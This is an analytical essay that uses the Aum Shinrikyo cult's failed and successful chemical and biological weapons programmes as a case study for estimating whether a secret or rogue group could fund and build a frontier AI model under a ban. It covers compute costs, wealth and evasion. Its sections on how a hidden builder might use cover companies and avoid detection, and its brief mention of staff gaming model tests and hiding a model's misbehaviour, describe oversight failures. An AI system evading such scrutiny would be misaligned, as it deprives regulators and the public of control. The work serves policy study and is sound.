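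After the election, Asahara ordered his followers to produce botulinum toxin, an extremely powerful nerve poison made by a bacterium. On 20 to 40 occasions between March and July 1990, they released liquid that they believed contained the toxin. Their targets included the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases.

Meanwhile, Asahara invited followers to a seminar on a distant southern island, where they would be safe from the coming disaster. About a thousand people went, and many of them became monks and nuns. Nobody in Tokyo noticed the attack.

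Danzig and colleagues estimate that the cult made about 450 tonnes of the liquid, in some 50 batches of 9 tonnes each. The number of batches comes from Nakagawa's memory. Bleek notes that this much would have filled dozens of large trucks, and advises some scepticism about the figure. Almost all of the liquid was nutrient broth. One member fell into a tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

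The cult stopped its weapons work in late 1990 and started again in 1992 with anthrax. In the summer of 1993 it made between 10 and 40 tonnes of material, depending on the account, and released it in Tokyo. One intended target was the crown prince's wedding parade, but the equipment broke down. Several members accidentally breathed in the material and stayed healthy. Scientists later analysed a sample and found a harmless strain of the kind used to vaccinate animals. The cult then went back to botulinum toxin and tried to use it at a subway station five days before the sarin attack in 1995, but this also had no effect.

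Nobody is known to have been harmed by any of this. A few illnesses could have gone unrecognised, since no doctor was looking for them, but the cult members stayed healthy, which is good evidence that the material was useless. This was not obvious at first, and in 1995 the subcommittee reported that the Japanese authorities believed Aum had made botulinum toxin.

The failures also make the attacks hard to count. Nakagawa wrote in a letter to Danzig that the 1990 releases could be called 20 to 40 attacks, one series of attacks, or no attack because the liquid did not contain the toxin. His memory was sometimes inconsistent. In one interview he said a single test mouse had died after exposure, and in a later one he said more than a hundred had.

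Another well-known story, that Aum tried to acquire the Ebola virus, may not be true. Asahara took a group of followers to Zaire in October 1992, officially to give medical help. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* says they went to acquire the virus, and the Senate staff found this "entirely believable". Danzig's team found no evidence that anyone on the trip tried to get it. They think the story grew from a remark by Endo that the group might have come across Ebola patients.

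### The chemical programme

In the summer of 1993 Tsuchiya made his first 10 to 20 grams of sarin, a nerve agent that German chemists discovered in the 1930s. By November he had made 600 grams, and according to prosecutors the cult made another 30 kilograms in February 1994. The cult first used sarin in two failed attempts to kill the leader of Soka Gakkai, a rival religious movement. In the second, members poisoned one of their own men, who survived because they had brought an antidote.

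The cult's sarin first killed people in the city of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994. Asahara expected three judges there to rule against the cult in a land dispute, so his followers released sarin near the judges' homes. The judges survived. Japan's Ministry of Justice counts eight dead and about 140 injured, based on the trial records.

On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on three lines of the Tokyo subway that meet at Kasumigaseki, the district of government ministries and the police headquarters. The ministry counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. The injury figure is the number of people who received compensation from the state. Danzig and colleagues cite 6,252 injured, but think that only several hundred suffered severe physical harm. Some of them still had problems with memory and movement seven years later.

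The cult made a second nerve agent, VX, and used it against people it considered enemies, killing one man in December 1994 and injuring two others that winter.

The deaths in the ministry's 13 cases add up to 29. Sarin killed 21 people and VX killed one. Cult members strangled, suffocated or fatally drugged the other seven, about a quarter of the total, using simple methods that cost almost nothing.

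By contrast, the most expensive part of the chemical programme killed nobody. In 1993 the cult began building a sarin factory, known as Satyam No. 7, at its compound near Mount Fuji. About 100 members worked on it, and Danzig's team quotes an estimate of $30 million for the building and its contents. Prosecutors said the cult planned to make 70 tonnes of sarin within 40 days of the factory's completion. That would have been 1.75 tonnes a day, close to the two tonnes a day that Asahara reportedly ordered.

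The factory never produced finished sarin. The cult declared it complete in September 1993, but only the early stages of the process worked, and leaks and a serious accident followed. Operations stopped in December 1994. All the sarin that killed people came from small-scale laboratory work. The laboratory's 30-kilogram batch was roughly 1/2,300 of the amount the cult had planned to make in the factory.

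Researchers took a long time to establish this. The Senate staff reported in 1995 that the factory had made the 30 kilograms before an accident closed it. The first edition of *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Danzig, Yuki, Hough and colleagues, still said it had made a small amount. The team withdrew that claim in the second edition, after Tsuchiya and Nakagawa both told them that the factory had never reached production.

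Nakagawa also thought that the cult would have reached mass production in a few more years. That is possible, because its members kept trying after each failure and improved some of their equipment. But his opinion is weak evidence, because he was a doctor and only one of the factory's planners had operated a chemical plant, and only for a year.

Aum's laboratory work was more dangerous than the death toll suggests. The cult destroyed most of its stock in early 1995 because it feared a police search, so it had to make new sarin in a hurry for the subway attack. The new batch was about half as pure as the sarin used in Matsumoto. The attack might have killed many more people if the cult had still had its earlier stock.

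### Uranium, lasers and earthquakes

Other projects hardly got beyond the first enquiries. Hayakawa's notebooks contained the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?" and several prices, but the subcommittee's staff could not tell whether he had discussed a purchase with anyone. In September 1993 Asahara and 24 followers visited the Australian farm to look for uranium. They talked about shipping ore to Japan in drums. The cult sold the farm about a year later. Nakagawa said nobody had formally ended the uranium project, which was "pushed aside" as enthusiasm faded.

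Australian police later concluded that the cult had tested nerve agent on sheep at the farm. The police had found 29 dead sheep and traces of a chemical that sarin leaves behind when it breaks down. A chemist who reviewed the data for Danzig's team was not convinced, because ordinary decay might have produced the same test results. Nakagawa dismissed the story as an internet rumour, and the question remains open.

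Members tried to steal research for laser weapons from the electronics company NEC and from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in late 1994. In 1995 they spent weeks in a Belgrade museum trying to learn how to build an earthquake machine from the papers of Nikola Tesla, the electrical inventor, who had experimented with the idea. Hayakawa's papers also listed prices for a Russian space rocket. None of this produced a weapon. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) conclude from the nuclear and chemical projects that even rich violent groups face many obstacles to building what they want.

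The cult did somewhat better with ordinary guns. It planned to make 1,000 copies of a Russian assault rifle, and more than 100 members worked on them. They made many parts and finished at least some rifles before the police arrived.

### The warnings that the authorities missed

Police had reason to suspect Aum more than five years before the subway attack. In November 1989, Sakamoto, one of the cult's best-known critics, disappeared with his family. Relatives found an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' home, where Nakagawa had dropped it during the murders. Police went to question Asahara 16 days after the murders, but he was already in Germany with several of the killers. Nobody faced charges for the murders until 1995.

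In October 1990 police arrested three leaders for fraud over the land in Namino. They did not know that the cult was preparing to make chemical weapons there, and they did not find out. The leaders expected a search and dismantled everything, which set the weapons work back by more than a year.

In the summer of 1993, people living near the cult's building in the Kameido district of Tokyo complained of a terrible smell and of a jelly-like substance that fell around it. Some pets and local birds reportedly died. Police officers visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The smell came from the cult's anthrax project. The strain was harmless, so a test would not have saved anyone from anthrax, but it could have shown the police, a year before the deaths in Matsumoto, what the cult was trying to do.

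After those deaths, detectives found weedkiller in the home of one of the victims and focused on him as a suspect. Meanwhile, an anonymous letter to the Japanese press implicated Aum and described the attack in surprising detail. In July 1994, people near the Mount Fuji compound reported strange smells. After a second leak in November, the police took soil from just outside the compound, and testing found a chemical that was clear evidence of sarin production.

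On 1 January 1995 the national newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the discovery. Cult members spent the next weeks destroying chemicals and hiding equipment, and Murai put a statue of the Buddha at the factory's entrance. The police still did not search the compound. No Japanese law at the time banned making poison gas, so they needed evidence of some other crime, such as murder or kidnapping. They were also wary of religious organisations, which had strong legal protection.

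Some of this was probably less clear at the time than it seems now. Danzig and colleagues point out that someone who knew only about the uranium project could reasonably have thought the cult strange but basically harmless. But the police did not need to understand the weapons programmes to investigate the murders, and several of the men who killed the Sakamotos later took part in the chemical attacks.

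In March 1995 a fingerprint finally connected a member to a kidnapping, and the police planned a large search for 22 March. The cult heard about it, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found documents indicating that followers in the armed forces had warned it. Asahara's followers attacked the subway on the morning of 20 March, as police staff were arriving for work, and the police carried out the search two days later.

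## Why did Aum fall short, and do other groups do better?

Aum had money, scientists, land and years of light police attention, but its biological weapons harmed nobody and its factory never produced sarin. Researchers variously blame a lack of practical skill, an erratic leader, too much secrecy, or carelessness. The failure is more reassuring if secrecy caused it, because any secret group would face the same problems, whereas a more careful group could avoid Aum's careless mistakes.

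### Practical skill

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn from practice and colleagues because written instructions do not convey it. Danzig thinks biological weapons require far more of it than chemical ones. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A trained chemist, by contrast, can "follow the recipe", he said.

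The cult's two main scientists fit this pattern. Tsuchiya, the chemist, learned to make sarin mostly by reading scientific papers. Endo also relied on reading, but he had trained on viruses and was trying to make weapons from bacteria. Danzig and colleagues compare his task to learning a sport or a foreign language, which books can only partly teach. Switching from one microbe to another also meant more or less starting again.

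But two men are a very small sample, and Tsuchiya may simply have been the better scientist. Danzig's team accepts that this mattered but thinks the general differences between the two fields mattered more. Ordinary businesses buy many of the chemicals the cult needed, so its orders did not stand out. Dangerous microbes were much harder to get. There are also more engineers who can build a chemical plant than who can grow bacteria in bulk.

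The chemists could also check their work faster than the biologists could. A chemist can test the strength and purity of a batch within an hour. Biological tests are slower and often need animals, and living material can change in storage. The cult therefore had a fairly good idea of what its chemists had made, but never knew what its biologists had made. When the attacks failed, Endo blamed the sprayers and others blamed the bacteria. Danzig and colleagues still cannot tell whether Endo once had a lethal strain of anthrax and lost it, or never had one.

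Lack of skill also helps explain why the sarin factory failed. Tsuchiya could make grams of sarin from published instructions, but a factory needed people who had run industrial plants. Joyu tried and failed to recruit Russian engineers who had made sarin.

### An erratic leader and his beliefs

Nehorayoff and colleagues put more blame on the cult's unchecked fantastical thinking, the limits its ideology imposed, and Asahara's capricious leadership.

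Aum had plenty of fantastical ideas. Bleek mentions plasma guns that would turn people into atoms, and mirrors several miles wide that would orbit the Earth and reflect sunlight. These ideas probably did little damage to the weapons work, because the cult had money to spare and its chemistry and biology rested largely on real science. Fantasy did more harm inside the serious projects. Two senior members said the anthrax team knew it had a harmless vaccine strain and planned to make it lethal by "genetic engineering", which Bleek thinks was almost certainly beyond the team's ability. The cult then made tonnes of the material without any evidence that it was dangerous.

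Aum's ideology left it with worse equipment and fewer people to draw on. The cult preferred to make things itself, which Danzig and colleagues attribute to doctrine and paranoia, and perhaps to extreme thrift. Its homemade sprayers clogged, overheated and caught fire. The cult also kept most of the women close to Asahara out of the violent work, including Hisako Ishii, officially its second-in-command.

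Asahara's followers treated his orders as the will of God, even when they made no sense. He demanded attacks at short notice, and his deputies set production targets that nobody could meet. The rush to finish the sarin factory led to bad welding, and corrosive liquid leaked onto the floor. CNAS reported that senior members also exaggerated the progress of their projects to please him.

Rank counted for more than skill in Aum. Endo owed much of his high position to his religious standing and his fundraising. He came up with the idea that followers should swallow physical traces of their guru, and they paid thousands of dollars to drink Asahara's blood. His position protected a programme that kept failing. Tsuchiya, probably the cult's most capable scientist, had almost no power. In April 1994 he protested when the cult adopted a production method he thought worse than his own. By his account,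 Murai reprimanded him severely, and the cult went ahead with the other method.

The biologists and the chemists had the same leader and beliefs, so leadership and beliefs cannot explain why the chemists did better. They do help explain why the chemists achieved less than they could have. Poor management probably also did more damage in biology, where tests were slow and unclear, so a failing leader could keep finding excuses.

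### Secrecy and the terrorist's dilemma

A company can advertise for a specialist, but Aum mostly chose the closest match among its trusted believers, so an expert on viruses ended up running its bacterial programme. It also could not easily ask outsiders for a second opinion. Danzig and colleagues think secrecy limited the cult badly and expect it to limit other groups that try the same thing.

Some of this secrecy was unnecessary, given how slow the police were to investigate. Secrecy also hindered Aum more in getting expert help than in getting goods, which the cult could buy through front companies.

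In *The terrorist's dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro asks whether the methods that violent groups use to control their members also make the groups easier to catch. Leaders and members want different things. A member might steal money, do sloppy work, or attack a target that the leader wanted to leave alone. A lawful employer deals with this through accounts, written reports, inspections and, if necessary, the courts. The police can seize any accounts and reports that a secret group keeps, but without them its leader cannot tell what members are doing. Each measure that protects the group therefore makes it harder to control or less efficient.

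The size of the team raises the same difficulty. Suppose each person who knows the real purpose of a project has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance of exposure over three years is then about 17% if six people know (1 − 0.99¹⁸) and about 95% if a hundred know (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The 1% is only an illustration, but the comparison shows why a leader would want to tell very few people.

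Aum did this by not telling most of its workers what they were making. But workers who don't know what a machine is for are unlikely to notice that it won't work.

Longer projects make the dilemma worse. Danzig and colleagues say that, as a rule of thumb, a bomb-maker needs days, a chemist making a chemical weapon weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years. A frontier training effort also takes years, so a builder who had to work in secret would have to keep a large team quiet for about as long as a nuclear terrorist would.

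### Would a more competent group succeed?

Bleek thinks Aum's biological programme struggled as much because the cult bungled it as because the work was hard, and that later groups may be more competent. Asahara instead decided that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Bleek does not think one better decision would have made the programme succeed. Even with a dangerous microbe, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it. Its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and their crude equipment would have spread it poorly.

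When a project has to get past several obstacles in a row, moderate improvements in competence compound. A group that faces four obstacles, with a 50% chance of getting past each, succeeds about 6% of the time. If its chance at each rises to 80%, it succeeds about 41% of the time. Nobody knows the real figures, but a group would not have to be brilliant to do much better than Aum.

Researchers disagree about whether a violent group can be competent in the ordinary way. Danzig and colleagues attribute much of Aum's bungling to secrecy and a hierarchy that gave power to the wrong people, and they expect other terrorist groups to suffer from both. But Aum's failures don't reassure them, because they think other groups could succeed by trial and error, given enough time.

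Events since 1995 give some support to each side. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the subway attack, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared happened in that time, but the Islamic State later made and used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria.

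*Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (Lucey, 2021) compares the Islamic State with Aum and concludes that a violent group is more likely to pursue chemical weapons if it has a safe place to work and can change its technical approach, for example by turning to a simpler weapon. This is plausible, since the Islamic State governed territory where no police force could search its workshops. But both groups made chemical weapons, so comparing them cannot show what stops a group from making any.

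### Groups that built what they wanted

Some violent and criminal groups have been much better engineers than Aum. *Designing Danger* (Journal of Strategic Security, 2016) collects six case studies of difficult engineering by such groups. Researchers at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, led the project, and Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, paid for it. The researchers used the same questions to study why each group took on its project, how it did the work and how the work turned out. Ackerman (2016) then compared the cases.

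Aum was one of the six cases. The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, made its own mortars. The Colombian rebel group FARC built submarines to smuggle drugs. The Zetas, a Mexican criminal organisation, ran a radio network across much of Mexico, and Hamas dug attack tunnels from Gaza into Israel. The sixth case was the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to other countries.

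FARC's submarines show how such projects can succeed. Over about two decades, the group went from disposable speedboats to reusable vessels that could travel underwater, changing its designs as the authorities got better at finding its boats. START attributes this success to the group's money, people, influence, safe havens and culture of learning. The IRA's mortar programme had similar advantages. Ackerman (2016), in *The Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Development of Mortars*, says it began with a tactical need and succeeded because the group was well organised and had the materials, expertise and somewhere to work.

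Groups seem most likely to attempt hard engineering when their circumstances change, their existing technology is no longer adequate and they cannot get a replacement elsewhere. According to START, this was arguably true of the IRA, FARC and the Zetas. It was less true of Aum, which could kill people with simple methods and wanted exotic weapons because of its beliefs.

Ackerman links five characteristics to attempting and succeeding at this kind of work. Aum had most of them.

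| Characteristic | Did Aum have it? |
|---|---|
| A taste for risk | Yes. Repeated accidents did not stop it. |
| Large resources over a long period | Yes. It had plenty of money and worked on weapons, with a break, from 1990 to 1995. |
| A specialised unit in a fairly safe place | Mostly. It had a science ministry and its own compounds, but fear of searches interrupted the work. |
| Perseverance after setbacks | Yes, although it often switched from one weapon to another. |
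| Expertise, or an easy way to get it | Only in part. It had able young scientists but lacked specialists and industrial experience. |

Expertise is the obvious gap, which supports Danzig's explanation. But the list may be incomplete, because it leaves out honest reporting and a leader who listens to the best engineer, both of which Aum lacked.

The successful groups also chose easier projects. Mortars, boats, radios and tunnels already existed, and a group could use an early version, learn from it and improve the next one. FARC could recover the cost of its vessels by using them to carry drugs. Aum tried to go from small batches of sarin to mass production in one step, and its unfinished factory was useless.

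Ackerman presents the findings as hypotheses for later research to confirm. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five characteristics, especially when most of the groups had several of them. The sample may also make violent groups look more capable than they are, because projects that failed early and quietly leave little for researchers to study. Perseverance is a doubtful predictor because it is hard to recognise until a group has had setbacks. The Khan network is the weakest evidence of what private people can do alone, because Khan had worked for a state and sold to states.

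### What Aum's failures imply for AI

A private builder would need scarcer equipment than Aum did. A hundred thousand H100 chips would have cost about a hundred times as much in 2025 as the cult's sarin factory did, and they are much harder to get than ordinary industrial chemicals. This is a serious obstacle for a builder who has to hide, but less of one for a lawful builder, because running a data centre is a legitimate reason to order chips.

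Staffing is also a problem for a builder, especially a cult. AI work involves tacit knowledge too, and a group that recruits only believers could easily put someone with the wrong training in charge, as Aum did with Endo. A team that had trained a small model from published instructions would be where Tsuchiya was in 1993, with a real result but no experience of doing the work at full scale. The AI team would have one advantage, because developers can often predict from small training runs how well a larger model will learn. But these predictions assume that the chips, network and software all keep working, and keeping thousands of machines running together takes experience.

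Dishonest reporting could ruin an AI project, as it damaged Aum's weapons programme. Staff who are afraid of their leader can report only the tests a model does well on, or train the model on the test questions so that it scores highly. The leader may then spend a fortune scaling up a method that doesn't work, just as Aum brewed tonnes of harmless liquid. If the project does produce a capable model, staff might be too afraid to tell the leader when it misbehaves, which would make it more dangerous for everyone else.

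Lying about progress would be harder in AI, however, because results come quickly. Engineers can watch a model's errors fall during training and test it on programming or mathematics problems the same day, so an AI team's leader could not spend years blaming the equipment, as Endo did. In this respect AI is closer to Aum's chemistry than to its biology. Quick results help the builder, but they help less with safety. A good score on a programming test does not show how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation, so a builder could know that a system was powerful long before knowing whether it was safe.

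AI builders also benefit because a failed training run injures nobody. This probably would not make a fanatical group more determined, since accidents never stopped Aum. The larger benefit is that fewer people would notice the failures. Foul smells brought Aum complaints from neighbours and visits from the police, whereas a failed training run looks much the same from outside as a successful one. But two months on 100,000 rented chips, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, would cost about $290 million, so a private builder could learn by trial and error, as Aum did, only if most of the trials were small.

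Published methods help too. Tsuchiya made much of his progress by reading, and AI researchers publish much more of what they know than weapons scientists do, including working code and complete open-weight models. But the leading companies keep many of their newest methods secret, so a builder who relied on public sources would start some way behind them.

AI also removes a problem that Aum never solved in its biological attacks, which was getting the weapon to its victims. A capable model can act through any computer connection its owner gives it, and anyone with the weights can copy it. This matters most for the risk of losing control of the model. A group that wanted a model only for advice on making a biological weapon would still have to grow the microbe and spread it.

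Whether the work is legal makes the biggest difference. A rich founder working legally can keep proper accounts, hire outside experts and dismiss people who exaggerate, so the terrorist's dilemma barely applies. Aum is therefore a poor guide to what a lawful AI company could achieve.

A destructive group could use a legitimate organization as cover. Aum ran a hospital, which Danzig and colleagues say gave it an excuse to buy biological supplies. An AI company would be much better cover, because the product it sold and the system its leader wanted could be the same model. Its engineers would not have to share the leader's aims, or even know about them.

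A ban would remove most of these advantages. Once the work itself was illegal, every engineer would know enough to report it. The builder would then have to choose between a team small enough to trust and one large enough to do the work.

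## What does a frontier effort cost, and who can pay?

Even a small, trusted team needs computing power, which is the largest expense in AI. Aum could afford the roughly $30 million its sarin factory cost. Published figures for the cost of an AI model range from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions, mostly because they include different expenses.

### The price of one run

The smallest figures cover only the final training run, on rented chips. Denain and Wu estimate them with this formula:

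cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak is a chip's top speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed a developer gets in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours, so the result is in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour).

Suppose a developer does a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s, which peak at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and gets 25% utilisation. Each chip then does about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour, so the run needs about 112 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $225 million. A hundred thousand chips would finish it in about 47 days.

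Cost estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Denain and Wu assume that chip utilisation in pre-training is between 15% and 35% and that a chip-hour costs between $1.50 and $3, so their estimates for the same run range from $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips even less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating answers.

Renters were also paying more than $2 an hour in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 as the price in actual deals in mid-October and $3.53 as the typical advertised price. At $2.74, the run in the example costs about $308 million, which any billionaire has on paper.

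### The work behind the final run

A builder who can pay for the final run still needs several times as much for the rest of the research compute. OpenAI's final runs took about 10% of its total spending on research compute in 2024. If the $225 million run took the same share, the total would be about $2.3 billion. It would be $1.8 billion at Z.ai's share of 12%, and about $1 billion at MiniMax's 23%.

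The higher totals are more believable. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu think could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, although this is a lower bound because the research behind those models is still in the total. Z.ai's spending figure leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share is probably below 12%.

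Developers also seem to spend more on experiments than they used to. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated, mainly from GPT-3 and other models of that period, that all the work on a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The figures for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax imply 4 to 10 times. The comparison is rough because the older estimate measures compute and the newer one measures spending, which includes the cost of chips that sit idle between experiments.

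Salaries are a further cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of four models, including GPT-4, and much of that pay was in shares. A legal start-up can offer shares that might become very valuable, but a hidden project would probably have to pay in cash.

The run in the example is probably also too small to count as a frontier run at the end of 2026. Cottier and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of the largest final runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They put GPT-4's final run at $40 million and expected the largest runs to reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027. If the final run accounts for a tenth of the research compute, a frontier effort needs about $10 billion of compute. This estimate extrapolates from models released before 2024, but the leading companies' accounts suggest that it is,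 if anything, low.

### What developers spend in a year

| Developer and period | Compute spending | Does it include serving customers? |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | No |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 | $433 million | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2025 (training only) | $4.1 billion | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 (research only) | $5 billion | No |
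| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | Nearly $10 billion in three months, or close to $40 billion a year | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About $50 billion | Yes |

Someone who built a model only for private use could avoid most of the cost of serving customers, which means running finished models to answer people's requests. The rows that leave out this cost are therefore the better guide to what a private builder would spend. Epoch AI based the 2025 figure for Anthropic on press reports of the company's own projections. It separates $4.1 billion for training from $2.7 billion for serving customers, so training took about 60% of the compute spending.

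Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the source for Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 totals, does not separate training from other spending in the 2026 figure. If training still took 60%, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on it in three months. The 60% is only a guess, because Anthropic now has far more customers and training's share may have changed.

The cost of a frontier effort is rising quickly. In 2023, Anthropic spent less on compute than any billionaire was worth. Since then, its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

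Anthropic and OpenAI pay these bills with money from customers and investors, not one person's savings. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, so customers covered nearly all of the company's costs. OpenAI relies more on investors. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). A builder who kept a model secret would have no customers and probably few investors, so the builder or close supporters would have to pay for all the research.

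### Renting, buying and borrowing

A developer can also own the machines. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre, a size that leading companies now build, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the upfront cost spread over the life of the equipment, owning and running it costs about $8.5 billion a year. This figure depends mainly on how long the servers last, rising to about $13 billion if they last three years and falling to $7 billion if they last seven. The estimate is for a large American cloud company using grid power, so a newcomer might well pay more.

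Buying the hardware looks very wasteful for someone who wants only one training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the final run used up $40 million in hardware value and electricity. In the worked example, the 100,000 H100s would have cost about $3 billion to buy in 2025, compared with $225 million to rent for 47 days.

But the gap between buying and renting is much smaller once the experiments are included. If the whole effort takes ten times as much computing as the final run, the same 100,000 chips could do all of it in about fifteen months. The builder would then pay $3 billion for chips, plus buildings and electricity, instead of about $2.3 billion in rent. A builder who had to avoid questions from the companies that rent out chips might accept the extra cost, though buying that many chips would also attract attention.

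Lawful companies can also borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic.

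The lenders wanted protection against default. Broadcom, a chip company that profits from the deal, promised to absorb most of any loss on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest block of debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the part it didn't back, partly because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last.

So a founder with a credible business can use machines worth far more than everything the founder owns. This arrangement would be almost impossible under a ban, because it depends on long contracts, several large companies, and lenders who release the money in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives. Any of these companies or lenders could stop paying or tell the authorities.

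### How many people are rich enough

Forbes counted 3,428 billionaires for its 2026 list, 20 of them with more than $100 billion each, according to Outlook Business' *From Elon Musk to Mukesh Ambani* (2026). *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world* (Hong, 2026) reported a newer, slightly lower count in December.

Between 112 and 401 people have at least $10 billion, based on a partial list of Forbes ranks published by Scripps News. Rupert Murdoch and family ranked 112th with $22.7 billion, and Les Wexner and family ranked 402nd with $8.8 billion. If wealth falls smoothly between those ranks, about 340 people have at least $10 billion.

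Elon Musk is by far the richest person in the world. Forbes put his fortune at $839 billion, and SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 made him the first trillionaire, "at least on paper", according to CBS News' *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO*. Just before the listing, Google co-founder Larry Page, the second-richest person, had an estimated $288 billion.

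Most very large fortunes exist on paper, as shares in a company that the owner founded or inherited. Rich lists value those shares at the current market price, but an owner who sold a large part at once would push the price down and might lose control of the company. The owner would also owe tax. In the United States, federal tax on long-held shares can reach 23.8% of the gain, so a founder who sold $1 billion of shares that had originally cost almost nothing would keep about $760 million. After a company first lists its shares, its founders and staff usually have to wait months before they can sell.

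Owners often borrow against their shares to avoid selling them. Banks lend only part of the shares' value, and if the price falls, they can demand more collateral or sell the shares. These loans are therefore a risky way to pay for years of research that earns no revenue.

Selling shares is also public, because American law requires a listed company's directors, senior executives and owners of more than 10% to report sales within two business days. Journalists follow these reports closely, so a founder who suddenly raised $2 billion this way would face questions. Someone who had already sold a business or who held cryptocurrency could spend money more quietly.

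Nobody publishes figures on how much cash the very rich could raise within a year or two. The table therefore shows two cases, in which people could spend either everything they own or a tenth of it. The counts use the Forbes ranks, with estimates for the gaps between them.

| What the money would buy | Cost | People able to pay if they could spend everything | People able to pay if they could spend a tenth |
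|---|---|---|---|
| The final run in the worked example | $225 million | 3,428 | About 1,800 |
| All the research compute behind that run | $2.3 billion | About 1,800 | About 110 |
| Anthropic's training compute for 2025 | $4.1 billion | About 1,000 | About 50 |
| Compute for a frontier effort in late 2026, on the 2.4-fold trend | $10 billion | About 340 | 20 |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion | About 55 | 1 |

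A tenth may be too cautious for someone who is determined and has several years to sell assets. But the table shows how much the number of possible builders depends on the size of the project. If it cost only $225 million, 1,800 billionaires could pay for it even in the cautious case, but only 20 could pay for a full frontier effort. If one in a hundred of them would defy a ban, the expected number of builders would be 18 for the smaller project and 0.2 for the full effort.

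If a ban stopped frontier AI from advancing, would-be builders would have time to save. But many of the people most interested in AI hold much of their wealth in AI companies. Hong reports that AI makes up nearly 40% of the fortunes of "moonshot billionaires". A ban on training would probably cut the value of their shares sharply, just when an owner who wanted to defy it needed to sell.

### Aum's money in 2026 dollars

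American consumer prices are about 2.2 times what they were in 1995, so the $1.5 billion that one of Aum's leaders claimed for the cult would be roughly $3.3 billion in 2026 dollars. The lower estimates of $1 billion and $300 million would be about $2.2 billion and $660 million.

On paper, the richest version of Aum, with $3.3 billion, could have paid for all the research compute in the worked example, or for MiniMax's yearly research compute more than twenty times over. But the same money would have covered only about a month of Anthropic's compute bill in the summer of 2026, or a twelfth of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

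Much of Aum's wealth was property, so the cost of its sarin factory, nearly $70 million in 2026 dollars, is a better guide to what the cult could spend on one project. At $2.74 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, this would pay for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a little under a quarter of the size of the worked example. A cult with Aum's budget could therefore afford a substantial final run if it knew exactly what to do and succeeded on its first attempt, though Aum itself rarely got anything right first time.

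### Can money buy the chips?

For most of 2026, money alone did not guarantee a supply of chips. The largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even this would not meet demand. In September, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), from the Korean news site iNews24, reported that the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour. Old chips normally get cheaper, but companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer ones were using H100s instead.

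Large customers also reserve capacity years ahead. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a company filing that puts Anthropic's signed commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. When Anthropic needed more at short notice, it had to buy $5 billion of compute at prices "significantly more" than those in its long-term contracts. A billionaire starting a laboratory this month would also have to buy compute at short notice, with less bargaining power.

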